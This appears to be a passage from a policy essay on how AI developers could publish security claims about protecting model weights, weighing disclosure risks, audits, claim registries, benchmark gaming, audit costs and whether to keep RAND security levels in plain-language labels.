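A developer can make a full claim without giving thieves much help, though some security staff will object that it can't. The format requires the developer to state which attackers it has excluded and how many environments it uses, but not how any control works. Foreign intelligence services will learn little from an admission that the developer can't stop them. The most sensitive fact is that a weak environment exists, and the example statement doesn't identify it. Auditors can read confidential material on the developer's premises or on devices it issues, as outside advisers do before mergers. Brundage and colleagues would publish a redacted summary and give the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators.

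Suspending a claim carries a greater risk, because it could alert other attackers to a break-in that the developer hasn't finished dealing with. A registry could reduce this risk by marking claims "under review" after routine changes as well as incidents, so that outsiders could not tell which had happened. Customers would not know the reason for the review either, but they would know not to rely on the claim.

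It is harder to stop developers from aiming for the number instead of for security. RAND warned against using its benchmarks as a compliance regime, Anthropic dropped its own lists of controls as too rigid, and the US Common Criteria scheme gave up EALs. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods, change the scope as they learn more, and protect their criteria from gaming. That works better when auditors assess goals rather than benchmarks, because a developer can't rehearse for an attack it doesn't know about. But the result then depends more on the auditor's skill, and two good auditors could reach different levels for the same system. Assessing the goal and also publishing which benchmark measures are missing would limit both problems, though it would make the report longer.

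A $1 million AAL-2 audit would be 0.2% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold and 5% for one with revenue of $20 million, so Illinois seems right to exempt smaller companies from its audits. A shortage of good auditors may be a bigger obstacle than the fees, as the Defense Department said of CMMC when it suspended outside assessments. But most of the claim format costs very little. A small developer can fill in every field itself and write "self-assessed", which would be more informative than an unexplained "SL3" from a large one.

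The best objection to the format is that it keeps the number, which looks like a measurement and suggests that somebody issued it. Anthropic no longer bases its industry recommendations on numbered safety levels. It now asks developers for a strong argument that, for instance, stealing the weights wouldn't make anyone much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Microsoft promised protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders without using a scale.

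Numbered levels do make it harder to fudge the wording, since "most attackers" can be read many ways, while SL3 has a published definition that critics can hold a company to. They also allow rough comparisons between developers. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk mitigation may be very different from another's, and without levels, an outsider has to compare long arguments or trust someone else to do it. Anthropic itself used a RAND level to indicate how much security it had in mind for the most capable models.

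A developer can first say which attackers its protection does and doesn't cover, then give the security level in brackets: "Protected everywhere against opportunistic hackers, but not against organised criminals or our own staff (RAND SL2, independently assessed, September 2026)." This wording is probably too long for a banner, and nobody appears to have tested whether buyers understand it better than "SL2" alone. Australian shoppers responded to a plain-text label with a precise promise about security updates, and a similar experiment with procurement officers would be cheap to run before anyone builds a registry.
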